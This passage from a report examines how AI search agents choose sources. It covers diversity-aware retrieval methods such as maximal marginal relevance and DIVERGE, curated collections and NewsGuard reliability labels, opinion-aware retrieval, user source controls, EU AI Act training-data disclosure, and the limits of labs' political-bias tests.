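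Developers can also retrain a model to give more varied answers. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) describes this as effective but expensive, and outsiders can't do it to a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning has made one small model less easily swayed by repetition, whereas instructions alone mostly failed. But nobody seems to have rebalanced a large corpus and then tested whether an agent chooses its sources more fairly.

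### Searching for more varied sources

Changing the search is cheaper than changing the model. A common method called maximal marginal relevance picks pages one at a time, each time taking the page with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest page already chosen

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. With λ at 0.5, a very relevant page (0.9) that nearly copies one already chosen (0.95) scores −0.025. A less relevant page (0.7) with mostly new content (0.3) scores 0.2, so the search picks the less relevant page.

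Selecting sources for variety can help or hurt. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that requires two Wikipedia articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours and one on King George V. Ordinary search returned the Honours articles for five different years but not the article on the king. Maximal marginal relevance avoided the repetition but also missed the king's article, returning "George Champagne" and "Julius Meinl V" instead. The researchers' own method, which penalises a page only if a more relevant page is close to it in meaning, found both articles.

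They found that seeking variety generally made results less relevant and answers worse when the collection contained little repetition. It helped when near-copies crowded the results and the question needed several pieces of evidence. They therefore recommend seeking variety only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires. This approach would suit the earlier case of nine copies of a press release and one independent study, where an ordinary search might return only the copies.

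However, choosing sources for varied text can leave out opposing opinions. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two pages with opposite views can use nearly the same words. Given "a higher minimum wage costs jobs" and "a higher minimum wage does not cost jobs", the software might drop one because the wording is so similar.

Even when an agent finds varied pages, it may not write varied answers. Hu and colleagues asked four models 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections, repeating each question ten times. They gave the answers a single score from 0 to 1 for variety and quality combined. On one collection, GPT-5.1 scored 0.329 with ordinary retrieval and 0.334 when the researchers re-ranked the pages for variety.

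Their own system, DIVERGE, scored 0.713. It writes an answer, lists the viewpoints covered so far, proposes a missing one, and searches the web for evidence on it. It then writes another answer from that viewpoint and revises it so that it still addresses the question. Across the models, this roughly doubled variety compared with asking the model repeatedly without search, and reduced quality by less than 2%.

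These results seem to conflict with Wright and colleagues' finding that retrieval made models' claims more diverse. This may be because Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts for each topic, which probably drew out different parts of the retrieved text, while Hu and colleagues repeated the same question.

DIVERGE needs several rounds of searching and writing, which take time and money. Its variety is spread over ten answers, so a person who saw only one would miss most of it. When the researchers examined 30 of its poor answers, 40% had partly strayed from what the user wanted and 30% gave overly generic advice. They warn that DIVERGE may still under-represent minorities. The model proposes the missing viewpoints itself, so it presumably can't look for one it has never learned about.

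### Curated collections and reliability labels

A curated collection limits an agent to documents that someone has approved. Curation greatly improved fact-checking in tests by DeVerna and colleagues, though mainly because the documents already contained the verdicts. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a news chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted, and NewsGuard pays the publishers the chatbot cites. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs Claude users who ask about voting to TurboVote, a non-partisan service.

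Curation gives whoever draws up the list a lot of power, and one mistake can affect every answer. A single approved source makes sense for polling locations, which have a correct answer and an official record of it. For news, a list of 12,000 publishers could still exclude a new local site or a blogger who was the only person to attend a council meeting. There seems to be no independent test of NewsGuard's chatbot yet. A good one would look for what the chatbot misses as well as errors in what it writes.

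Labels warn the reader about a source without changing the answer. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its ratings would appear beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for instance, the reader sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to proceed with maximum caution. Only subscribers to NewsGuard's browser extension see the labels.

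The announcement gives no evidence that the labels change what people believe or which sources they trust. The best evidence is a randomised trial of an earlier version of the extension, which labelled links in search results and social media. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did not measurably improve the average quality of the news people read, though it may have helped the heaviest readers of unreliable sites. Labels might do more in a chatbot. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* notes that people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI summary, so a label may be all that many of them learn about a source. But the label appears after the agent has written its answer, and it can't warn about pages that the agent used without citing.

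### Showing disagreement

An agent can also describe how its sources disagree instead of merging them into one answer. Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon built a system that does this for posts by online sellers and for hotel reviews. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each document by topic and records the opinion on each topic, its strength, and some details about the author. The search can then match opinions as well as topics.

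They measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the opinions retrieved and those in the whole collection, scored from −30 (strongly negative) to 30 (strongly positive). This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If half of all posts score 20 and half score −20, but three quarters of the retrieved posts score 20, then a quarter of the retrieved posts would have to move by 40 points, so the distance is 0.25 × 40 = 10.

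On the sellers' forums, the system reduced this distance by 18%, from 8.87 to 7.24. For hotels, it reduced it by up to 48%. Five people compared pairs of answers to 48 questions about the forums without knowing which system had written which answer. They preferred the new system's answers 79.2% of the time.

However, the retrieved posts came from fewer kinds of seller. The researchers grouped sellers by revenue, and the share of these groups that appeared in the posts fell from 78.3% to 68.1%. The share of experience levels that appeared fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. The search did represent the range of opinion better, so a developer who measured only opinions would have missed this loss.

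The method also depends on the collection being a fair sample of what people think, and widely copied press releases would distort that sample. On factual questions, showing disagreement can create false balance, as when chatbots presented the Pravda network's invented stories as one of several conflicting reports. Nobody has shown that the method works for political questions on the open web.

### Letting users choose

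A user can already ask an agent to rely on certain sources or avoid others. Some publishers also encourage readers to change their search settings. On the web page of *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), for example, Axios invites readers to add it as a preferred source, so that Google shows them more Axios stories.

Without such controls, people still choose sources indirectly when they choose a product. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 US Senate races. Miyazaki and Thompson report that Grok favoured the *New York Times* and Claude relied on Wikipedia, which few voters would have guessed when they picked a chatbot.

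Letting people control an agent's sources respects their different aims, but choosing sources well is hard. According to Pew Research Center, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true. Some people would choose sources they already agree with, and most would probably keep the default settings, so the defaults still have to be fair. Source controls also can't remove what a model learned in training. Their effect on the accuracy or balance of agents' answers is largely untested.

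### Disclosure of training data

Disclosure could change answers indirectly, if outsiders find gaps and slant in the training data and developers then fix them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that take data from the web must list the websites that supplied the most data.

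The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

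The prospect of fines seems to have had some effect. Before enforcement, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries. By 7 August 2026 all three had published at least one. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries. OpenAI had one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab found a summary.

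The lab mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which snapshots, so outsiders can't work out which pages the models learned from.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons such rules can fail. The required information may not serve their purpose, its accuracy may go unchecked, and publishing it may not change what developers or users do. All three apply here. The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, not to reveal political slant. The Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints. No study seems to have shown that a published summary led a developer to change its training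 mix.

Even a complete list of websites would miss much state news, because it also spreads as copies on unrelated sites. Waight and colleagues found those copies only because they could search the text of an open corpus. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which could be access to the whole dataset, a sample, or a tool that checks whether a particular document is in it. A tool that searched for passages would be far more useful for finding slant than a summary, and the developer could keep the full dataset private. None of this would show which pages an agent reads when it searches the web.

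### What the laboratories test

The laboratories' published tests of political even-handedness provide little evidence about the choice of sources. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search from its evaluation because search involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection. Those systems could introduce much of an agent's slant.

Anthropic's election report measures how often its models search the web but does not assess which sources they choose. Given more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Searching makes an answer more likely to be current, but an agent can search every time and still rely on poor sources. Novaknown reports that in NewsGuard's election audit, half of Claude's answers cited a partisan site that resembles a local newspaper. The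 audit's prompts targeted such sites.

A more useful test would record the queries an agent writes, the pages it finds and the pages it cites, as Miyazaki and Thompson did from outside the laboratories. It could then measure the excess lean of the citations, count the missing voices, and show whether a change to the search system improved results on one standard but worsened them on another. The laboratories could do this most easily because they have the complete search records of their own products.
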